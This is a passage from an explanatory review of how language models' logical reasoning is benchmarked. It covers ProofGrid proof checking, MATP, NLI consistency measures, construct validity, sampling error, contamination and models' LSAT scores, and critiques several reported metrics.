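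Rabern and colleagues also tested whether training a model to translate into logic and find countermodels helps it judge validity, since one way to judge an argument is to do both. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 100,000 translation problems and 100,000 countermodel problems. Its translation score rose from 8 to 96 percent and its countermodel score from 0 to 23 percent, but its validity score fell from 37 to 21 percent. Most of the fall came from replies that never gave a conclusion. The share of replies that gave one dropped from 97 to 61 percent, while accuracy among those replies dropped from 38 to 35 percent.

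The evidence against transfer is stronger for translation than for countermodels. A version trained only on translation reached 95 percent on that skill but gained only 3 points on validity, which is within the margin of error. The countermodel result is weaker evidence because a model that still fails three quarters of countermodel problems has little skill to transfer.

### Proofs that a program can check

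ProofGrid, the benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, look for errors in them or restore missing parts. The problems use letters in place of sentences, and most of the proofs are in a small formal language that the prompt explains in full. One of their examples has three premises: if A then B, if not A then C, and if C then D. The goal is to prove "B or D":

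1. Either A or not A.
2. Suppose A. Then B, and therefore B or D.
3. Suppose not A. Then C, then D, and therefore B or D.
4. B or D follows in both cases, so it is true.

The checker keeps a list of the statements that hold at each point, beginning with the premises. Each step must name a rule and the statements it uses. The checker checks that those statements are on the list and that the rule gives the stated result and, if so, adds the result. In step 2, it adds A temporarily to the list. When that step ends, it removes A and B and adds "if A then B or D". A proof that relied on B in step 3 would fail because B is no longer on the list.

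A strict checker also rejects proofs with trivial slips. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English, but its formal proof grouped "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r", while the proof language groups it as "p and (q and r)". Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, tolerant checker. It repairs missing brackets and semicolons, treats "not not A" as "A", ignores the order of the parts of an "and", and accepts proofs that swap the rules for extracting the left and right parts. It still stops when a conclusion doesn't follow from the statements on the list.

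They tested 24 models. The table gives the percentages for seven of them on three tasks.

| Model | Writing, strict checker | Writing, tolerant checker | Checking, verdict only | Checking, with first error | Gap-filling, tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 75 |
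| o3 | 53 | 80 | 92 | 82 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 21 | 60 | 82 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 51 | 23 | 1 |

The tolerant checker raised proof scores by 19 points on average. It made the least difference for GPT-4o, which rarely found a proof, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely made slips. DeepSeek R1 gained the most, 39 points. These 400 problems are easy by the standards of logic. Three quarters have three letters or fewer, so there are at most eight combinations of true and false to consider. On those problems, a model could decide whether the conclusion follows by checking each combination, without being able to write a proof.

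Models judged whether each of 300 proofs was correct, and half were. If a proof was wrong, they also had to find the first error and name its type. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing, but it got full credit for only 23 percent of the proofs. The gap between the two scores was 10 points for o3 and 2 or 3 points for the best models, so scoring only the verdict exaggerates the ability of weak models most.

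Four of the strongest models judged long proofs less accurately than if they had always answered "correct". They checked 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, 41 of which were correct, so always answering "correct" would have scored 82 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69 percent of its verdicts right.

**Filling gaps.** Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed parts of 200 correct proofs, on average about two thirds of each, and asked models to restore them. Any restoration that completes a valid proof counts as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points lower on this task than on writing proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that filling gaps can be harder because a model has to work out someone else's plan instead of following its own. However, the two tasks use different problems, which could account for part of the difference.

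Using several related tasks also lets the researchers compare a model's judgements across tasks. They found that models often write a proof containing an invalid step but reject the same step when shown it on its own. Such a model can recognise the error but fails to avoid it when writing a longer proof. A low proof-writing score alone wouldn't show whether a model has this problem or doesn't know that the step is invalid.

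Models also contradict themselves while checking proofs. In one proof, GPT-5 objected to a step from "not (not A and C)" to "A or not C", because the rule gives "not not A or not C" and the language requires a separate step to remove the double negation. In another proof, GPT-5 accepted the same shortcut. The shortcut is logically sound, so GPT-5 was inconsistent about the rules of the proof language, not about whether the conclusion followed.

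### Reasoning or notation?

Formal answers may test notation as well as reasoning, because someone who argues well in English might fail if the symbols are unfamiliar. The gap between the two checkers supports this objection, as do the errors in LogicSkills. About half of the 1,803 wrong translations had faults such as misplaced brackets, and the rest were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning.

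Problems with notation account for less of the models' difficulty with countermodels. Of the 2,020 wrong answers, 27 percent were malformed or incomplete. Even if all of those had been right, the ten models' average score would have risen only from about 33 to 51 percent, still far below their 84 percent average on validity.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that slips in a new language may be unimportant, but they give an argument for penalising them. Their language takes a few pages to describe, the prompt includes worked examples, and the symbols resemble those of common programming languages. A model that can't follow a few clearly stated rules has arguably failed a basic test of reasoning.

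This is a fair point about reasoning in general, but the tolerant score is more relevant to claims about inference from text, since nobody needs to know how a proof language groups "and" to understand a contract. But a model that takes the wrong half of an "and" may have made a slip or may not understand the rule, and the tolerant checker gives it credit either way. Benchmark builders should therefore publish both scores.

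They can also present the same problem in three forms: English with a label, formulas with a label, and formulas with a proof. A system that fails only on the last form has trouble writing proofs or using the proof notation, while one that fails only on the first has trouble with English.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof shows that an AI system working with a mathematician can produce an extremely long, valid deduction from precisely stated premises, but it doesn't test whether the system can work out what an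 ambiguous sentence in a news report implies.

### Checking arguments in ordinary language

Zheng, Li and colleagues let models argue in English and leave the formal notation to their tool, MATP:

1. A model reads the premises and a conclusion, explains its reasoning step by step, and answers true or false.
2. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and the steps into first-order logic.
3. The solver Vampire determines whether the premises prove each step, refute it or do neither.
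4. The tool collects the proved steps and checks whether they are enough, by themselves, to settle the conclusion.

The evaluation covered 10,830 answers from ten models. On PrOntoQA-OOD, a successor to PrOntoQA, the models' answers were about equally accurate, but their arguments differed greatly. More than 96 percent of DeepSeek R1's responses had no wrong steps and proved the answer. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without a valid proof.

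The solver also judged steps much better than language models prompted to do the same job. Zheng, Li and colleagues labelled the steps in 600 responses by hand and calculated each method's F1 score, averaged over the three verdicts. On FOLIO, MATP scored 84, compared with 45 for GPT-4o and 38 for DeepSeek R1. The two models often rejected correct steps that combined several premises.

MATP's procedure has two weaknesses. First, it checks each step against the premises, not the preceding steps, so it can't detect a leap. If a model's only step were to state the right conclusion, Vampire would prove that step from the premises, and the conclusion would then follow from the step. The procedure as described would count this as a perfect argument. A better check would limit how much a single step can infer, as ProofGrid's rules do. Second, the last stage leaves out any premise the model didn't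 repeat, so a concise but correct argument can count as incomplete.

If the tool writes the formulas, the model does not have to use formal notation, but translation errors can still affect the score. MATP failed to translate about a third of the answers to FOLIO problems, so its results there describe only the arguments that it could translate.

### Consistency across related answers

Consistency checks compare a system's labels on items whose answers are logically connected, and need neither proofs nor formulas. The swapped and linked pairs in the section on defining the labels are examples of such items. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) make others by splitting hypotheses into "atoms", statements that each contain one piece of information.

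In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Its atoms include "There are two people", which the premise entails, and "There are two people who are men", which it contradicts. Srikanth and Rudinger had a language model split 1,000 hypotheses in this way. Each model they tested then labelled the full pair, decided which atoms really followed from the hypothesis, and labelled those atoms against the premise. Its answers counted as consistent if they obeyed three rules:

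- If the hypothesis is entailed, every atom is entailed.
- If the hypothesis is contradicted, at least one atom is contradicted.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom is neutral and none is contradicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 46.3 |
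| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 46.9 |

GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o mini but more consistent, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. It was also consistent on three quarters of the items it got wrong. Those items are worth rechecking, because when a model's judgements are coherent but disagree with the gold label, the label may be wrong or the item may have another reasonable reading.

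Consistency can't replace accuracy, though, because a model that answered "entailment" to every question would be perfectly consistent but right only about a third of the time.

Only the first rule always holds. The second fails when the premise is "Exactly one of Ana and Ben is dancing" and the hypothesis is "Ana and Ben are dancing". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but its atoms, "Ana is dancing" and "Ben is dancing", are both neutral. A model that labels all three correctly would count as inconsistent. Such cases are probably rare in photo captions, but a test of logic would contain many. The third rule fails if the splitting leaves out the one detail that makes the hypothesis neutral, and Srikanth and Rudinger didn't check the SNLI atoms for omissions.

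The check also depends on how finely the hypotheses are split. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, used a different splitting program and found that 8,767 of 9,824 SNLI test hypotheses (89.2 percent) contained only one atom. For those, a consistency check amounts to little more than asking the model the same question twice. Labels derived from the atoms were 0.6 to 0.8 points less accurate than ordinary labels for all four models tested. This loss probably comes almost entirely from the 1,057 hypotheses with several atoms, in which case accuracy on those fell by about 6 or 7 points. One mislabelled atom is enough to spoil a derived entailment, so errors accumulate as the number of atoms grows.

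Srikanth and Rudinger's second measure tests whether models recognise the same fact in different contexts. It uses problems in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one problem, hikers' "long legs step across several logs at once", and in another, two workers "can easily touch the top of the train". Both sentences support the statement that the people are tall. All the models recognised this for the workers, but several missed it for the hikers.

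They sorted 1,761 problems into 349 groups by the fact at issue. If θ is a model's accuracy within a group, its "inferential consistency" is the average over groups of

θ² + (1 − θ)².

The consistency score is meant to be the probability that a model gets two problems about the same fact both right or both wrong. GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent, and Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that all the models have room for improvement.

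These scores seem to contain almost no information beyond accuracy. Suppose that a model with accuracy a makes its mistakes at random, regardless of the fact. Two different problems will then match with probability a² + (1 − a)². But the formula also pairs each problem with itself, and such a pair always matches. With about five problems per group, one pair in five is of this kind if larger groups count for proportionally more. The expected score is therefore

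1/5 + 4/5 × [a² + (1 − a)²].

| Model | Accuracy | Reported consistency | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

The other four models also come within half a point of the expected score. The results therefore provide no evidence that models understand some facts in every context and others in none. A more useful measure would count only pairs of different problems and subtract a² + (1 − a)² from the result.

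## Deciding what a score supports

A benchmark can have correct labels and careful scoring and still measure something other than what its builder intended. Srikanth and Rudinger's scores for inferential consistency, for example, were almost exactly what accuracy alone would predict, so they provided no new information about consistency. This is a failure of construct validity, a concept that psychologists developed for traits that nobody can measure directly.

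*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table applies four of them to an imaginary test of inference with "all", "some" and "no".

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover every important part of the ability | The test has valid and invalid inferences with all three words, including ones where a more specific noun preserves truth |
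| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models that do well also do well on the quantifier problems in FraCaS |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | Scores follow the FraCaS quantifier problems more closely than a geography quiz |
| Predictive | Scores forecast performance elsewhere | Models that do well make fewer mistakes about whom an insurance policy covers |

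Agreement between two tests is easy to overrate, because they can share a flaw. SNLI and MultiNLI, for example, contain similar annotation artifacts, so a model that exploits them will do well on both. Agreement between tests built in different ways is much better evidence.

Tests on the same subject can also rank models differently, which the results of a single test would not reveal. In Diddee, Yauney and colleagues' *BenchBrowser* (2026), some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked nearly last when they had to complete sentences about it.

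### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Other evidence was less common:

| The paper included... | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| an argument or evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
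| a comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| a human baseline | 32.4% |
| uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level). The share with good evidence must also be lower than the first row shows, because that row includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

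Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they think scores have probably risen over time partly because the questions appeared in models' training data. They wish its developers had kept some questions unpublished and analysed the models' errors. They also ask people to be clearer when they stretch the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

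### Estimating validity from scores

Researchers who have many models' scores on many tests can check convergent and discriminant validity with statistics. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the standard psychological model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is a shorter list of abilities that nobody observes directly, and e is error. The numbers in L, called loadings, measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. If two tests measure inference with quantifiers and a third measures geography, the first two should have high loadings on the same ability, and the geography test should have a lower loading on it.

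Kearns applied this to 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. Earlier researchers had found a single factor behind nearly all benchmark scores and interpreted it as general ability. Kearns argues that the factor mostly reflects model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. The thesis therefore changes the standard model so that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and a language model's size influences its abilities.

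| Version | Largest factor | Second-largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72% | 16% |
| With the S-shaped curve | 41% | 37% |
| With the S-shaped curve and size | 41% | 36% |

(The percentages are shares of the variation that the factors explain together.)

The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns added the curve, before size entered the model, so the table doesn't show that the factor was size. Other results support a weaker version of the argument. Size accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor, and removing its effect reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of what the tasks have in common therefore has some other explanation.

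Kearns also used the new model to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task.

The tasks on formal fallacies and logical deduction depended on the same factor as tasks about sarcasm and humorous names, so these scores provide no evidence of a separate logical reasoning ability. Tasks chosen to separate logic from other skills might give a different result.

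### Sampling error

Few readers can run an analysis like that, but anyone can check how precise a score is. For a score p on n independent items, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 90 percent on the 346 problems of FraCaS, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 346), or about 3.2 points either way.

When two systems answer the same items, the margin on each score matters less than the items on which only one of them is right. Suppose that system A scores 10 items higher than system B on FraCaS, a lead of 2.9 points:

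- If A alone is right on 20 items and B alone on 10, the lead is weak evidence. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 10 percent of the time.
- If A alone is right on 10 items and B alone on none, the lead is strong evidence. Equally good systems would do this about 0.2 percent of the time.

The two scores alone don't distinguish these cases, so benchmark builders should publish the answers to individual items.

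Differences are harder to detect when scores are high. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of errors (5 percent) as a rise from 80 to 81. They say detecting the smaller rise takes a hundred times as many items. That estimate seems too high, because scores near 100 percent vary less by chance. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor of about 12, which is still large.

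### People, training data and prompts

A human score is meaningful only if we know who took the test and under what conditions, including any time limit. A comparison with the average annotator favours a system that has learned to predict majority labels, as the section on disagreement explains. Wrong gold labels also matter, because they can prevent both people and machines from getting a perfect score.

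Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or something very close to them. Madaan and colleagues looked for it in two models whose training data they could search because they had trained the models themselves. They measured how much of each item fell within a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appeared in that data. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the items that had little or no overlap. The scores were nearly identical on all five of their NLI benchmarks, except in one ANLI comparison where very few items remained.

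Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain high scores on these benchmarks. Their evidence is good for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, but the smaller one scored no better than chance on three of the five benchmarks, so it had no high scores there to explain. The method also doesn't detect paraphrased or translated test items, and it can't be used on a commercial model whose training data are secret. For those models, the best safeguard is a test written after the training data were collected.

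The prompt can change a score as much as the model does. In the main experiment by Madaan and colleagues, the six models did poorly on four of the five benchmarks without examples, and much better with one example. The wording of a problem can also change the score. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested models on problems about the order of people in a line. GPT-4.1 scored 93 percent when the sentences used "in front of" and "behind", but 71 percent when the same problems used "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78 percent of the "left" and "right" problems, although half of the correct answers were "no".

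### Do the NLI benchmarks still separate models?

A saturated benchmark no longer separates the systems people want to compare. Madaan and colleagues tested for saturation in 2024 with three Llama and three Mistral models. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. The exception was αNLI, in which a system picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters both scored about 85 percent on it.

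They then read 40 of the largest model's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. One premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 annotators. On a strict reading the model is right, because the Cubans' dislike doesn't settle whether someone else would think annexation is a great idea.

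The choice of labels also affected the ranking. On the disputed MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58 percent against the original labels and 68 percent against the majority label from 100 votes. Switching labels moved it from just behind the largest Mistral model to just ahead of it.

Madaan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave the three labels with the distribution of human votes. Larger models came closer to the human distribution, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had found with earlier models, but all six models were still further from it than a second group of people was. The comparison is a little ambiguous because a probability of 60 percent for entailment could be a prediction that 60 percent of people would choose that label, or it could reflect uncertainty about the answer.

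Perez and colleagues' results show that ANLI still separated small open models in 2026. But if most of the remaining errors on MultiNLI were already disputable in 2024, that benchmark probably can't rank today's much stronger models by accuracy. Comparing the models' answers with the distribution of human votes may still be informative.

### From ReClor to a perfect LSAT

Law and business school admission tests contain questions about short arguments. Professionals write these questions to be hard for educated adults. For *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected 6,138 of them, mostly from the LSAT and the GMAT, because they considered NLI too limited, as it has only three labels and mostly concerns single sentences.

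In one question, drivers who choose to use headlights in daylight have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory doesn't reduce collisions. The task is to find the statement that best explains this. The answer is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it.

Yu and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the answer options, then grouped the test questions these classifiers could answer into an "easy" set. The best models of the time did well on the easy questions but scored close to random guessing on the rest. Graduate students did about equally well on both sets.

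Models' scores on the LSAT itself rose quickly. The maximum score is 180, and the median student admitted to Harvard Law School scores 174. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight newer models on the 77 questions of the April 2025 exam. The table shows the six strongest models' scores on that exam and, for comparison, on 1,037 older questions.

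| Model | April 2025 exam, correct out of 77 | Older questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 93.2% |

One mistake is still enough for a 180, so four of these models reached the maximum.

The result holds up well against the checks above. According to the cutoff dates that Ku lists, the exam was newer than any of the models' training data. Scores on it were close to those on the older questions, which the models could have seen. Neither changing the prompt nor shuffling the answer options significantly affected these six models' scores.

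The perfect score adds little, however. Kimi K2 Thinking made one mistake when Ku shuffled the options and three when it had to answer with only a letter. A model that gets 98 percent of such questions right has a 21 percent chance of a perfect run on 77 of them. Ku ran the six models with three prompts each, and 3 of the 18 runs were perfect, about as many as one would expect. The scores of 97 to 99 percent on over a thousand questions are better evidence of how good the models are.

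Turning off the models' step-by-step thinking also provides some discriminant evidence. Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 points on the older logical-reasoning questions but only 0.2 on reading comprehension, so the two sections seem to make different demands, at least on that model. GPT-5's losses were closer, at 3.8 and 2.7 points.

How well a score measures deduction depends on the questions in the test. Yu and colleagues sorted ReClor's test questions into 17 types. The most common involve finding a flaw (11.7 percent), an assumption the argument needs (11.4 percent) or something that would weaken it (11.3 percent). Only 4.6 percent ask what follows logically from a set of premises. If the April 2025 exam had the same mix, about two of its 50 logical-reasoning questions were of that type. Other types can also require deduction, since one common flaw is to treat "if A then B" as though it meant "if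 not A then not B". But tests of proof writing are a better way to find out whether a model can carry out long deductions.

Common sense may also contribute to the scores. *DivLogicEval* (2025) argues that nobody can tell whether higher scores on ReClor and LogiQA, a similar dataset based on the Chinese civil service exam, come from better logic or better common sense. Jiang and Zhai report that DivLogicEval's developers also found that GPT-3.5 scored higher on ReClor and the second version of LogiQA when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. But GPT-3.5 was weak on these questions, and the finding may not hold for models that answer nearly all of them correctly.

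Ku points out that LSAT scores predict first-year law school grades, and this is evidence of the exam's predictive validity for people. A person who does well on the exam usually has other skills that law students need, such as writing a long argument and remembering what a client said. A model might have those skills too, but its LSAT score isn't evidence of them until someone has tested whether the scores and skills are connected in models.

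Early results can also be repeated after they no longer describe current models. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a language model for legal and other professional work, still describes ReClor as a set on which state-of-the-art models "continue to struggle". That was true of the models of 2020, but it is hard to reconcile with Ku's results, especially since ReClor removes one wrong option from each original question, which makes the questions slightly easier. A claim about what models can do needs to name the models and give the date.

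### Do we need more sophisticated benchmarks?

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. **Validity.** A system that does well should be reliably good at the task, at least on the same kind of text.
2. **Reliable labels.** The builder should remove mistakes and have a policy for items on which careful readers disagree.
3. **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect differences that matter.
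4. **No reward for social bias.** A system shouldn't gain by relying on stereotypes. LoNLI shows why this matters for inference, since accuracy on one template depended on whether the sentence was about a male engineer or a female singer.

In 2021 they thought that no benchmark for a difficult, general language task met all four criteria. Meeting all four is expensive. They estimated that collecting ten labels for each of 500,000 NLI items would cost over $1 million.

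Other researchers want wider coverage. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, for example, call for datasets that mix precise and loose inference. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, describe a shift towards benchmarks that require unstated knowledge. In their example, Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank and is disappointed when it makes no sound. Readers conclude it is empty because they know coins rattle. People make such inferences all the time, so a test of everyday understanding that leaves them out has poor content validity.

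AL Jallad and colleagues want linguists to agree on a shared hierarchy of phenomena for diagnostic tests, comparable to an industrial standard. The present categories are confusing. The diagnostic set of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, puts "quantifiers" under word meaning and "quantification" under logic, while its Arabic counterpart treats quantification as a main category alongside logic. Common categories would make it much easier to check whether two tests of the same phenomenon agree, but they could also narrow what gets tested. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to write items about phenomena that are already well studied, and that such items are useful for diagnosing a known weakness but less useful for covering a whole task.

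Bowman and Dahl write that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such a collection can leave out skills that the task requires because the model used to select the items already had them. It can also reward a new model for making different mistakes instead of fewer, since the test contains only items the old model got wrong. ANLI's scores showed a version of this problem.

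Simple tests can still be informative if the builder can vary them. In Jiang and Zhai's problems, each sentence gives the order of two neighbours in a line, and the question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They wrote each problem in two equivalent ways, for example by changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffling the sentences. With up to 1,024 people in the line, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored over 99 percent on both versions. With 2,048 people, it scored 94 percent on the original version and 65 percent on the rewritten one.

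Pairing the two versions also shows instability that you can't see in the averages. GPT-5-mini scored 70 percent on one wording and 72 percent on the other, but in about a third of the pairs it got only one version right.

Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every size and in every wording. This seems too strict, since most people would also make mistakes with 2,048 names. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the task also has a shortcut, because the person at the front appears in only one sentence, which is enough to answer the question. The failures may therefore come from trouble finding or reading one sentence in a very long text rather than trouble following a long chain of reasoning. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would test whether a model can follow the chain.

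The objection that specialised tests have little to do with what people need is harder to answer. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Diddee and colleagues built a search tool that finds test items relevant to a described use, and found far fewer items for programming in Go than in Python. Someone who works in Go may therefore learn little from a good "programming" score. Similarly, an insurer choosing a system to read policies would learn more from testing it on 300 real clauses with exceptions than on a much harder set of logic puzzles.

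But a test on real clauses won't show why a system fails. If the system misreads "unless", a small set of simple sentences can show whether the problem is the word itself or the length of the clause, so the builder needs both tests. Making a test harder is worthwhile when the best systems have stopped making real mistakes on it and people still need to choose between them.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

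Ku concludes that "the upper bound of logical reasoning ability" is no longer exclusive to humans. The evidence doesn't support this wording, because the highest score on an exam isn't the upper limit of an ability. Two people who both score 180 may differ greatly in how well they reason about harder problems. Also, most of the questions involve evaluating arguments rather than working out what follows from premises. The models received the questions one at a time, whereas human candidates work through whole sections under a time limit.

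A version that the evidence does support would be:

Five language models from 2025 each missed at most three of the 77 multiple-choice questions on the April 2025 LSAT, which was newer than their training data. Four of them missed at most one question, which was enough for the top score of 180. On 1,037 older questions, all five scored between 97 and 99 percent. These models can analyse short arguments in everyday English well enough to match the exam scores of the strongest human candidates.
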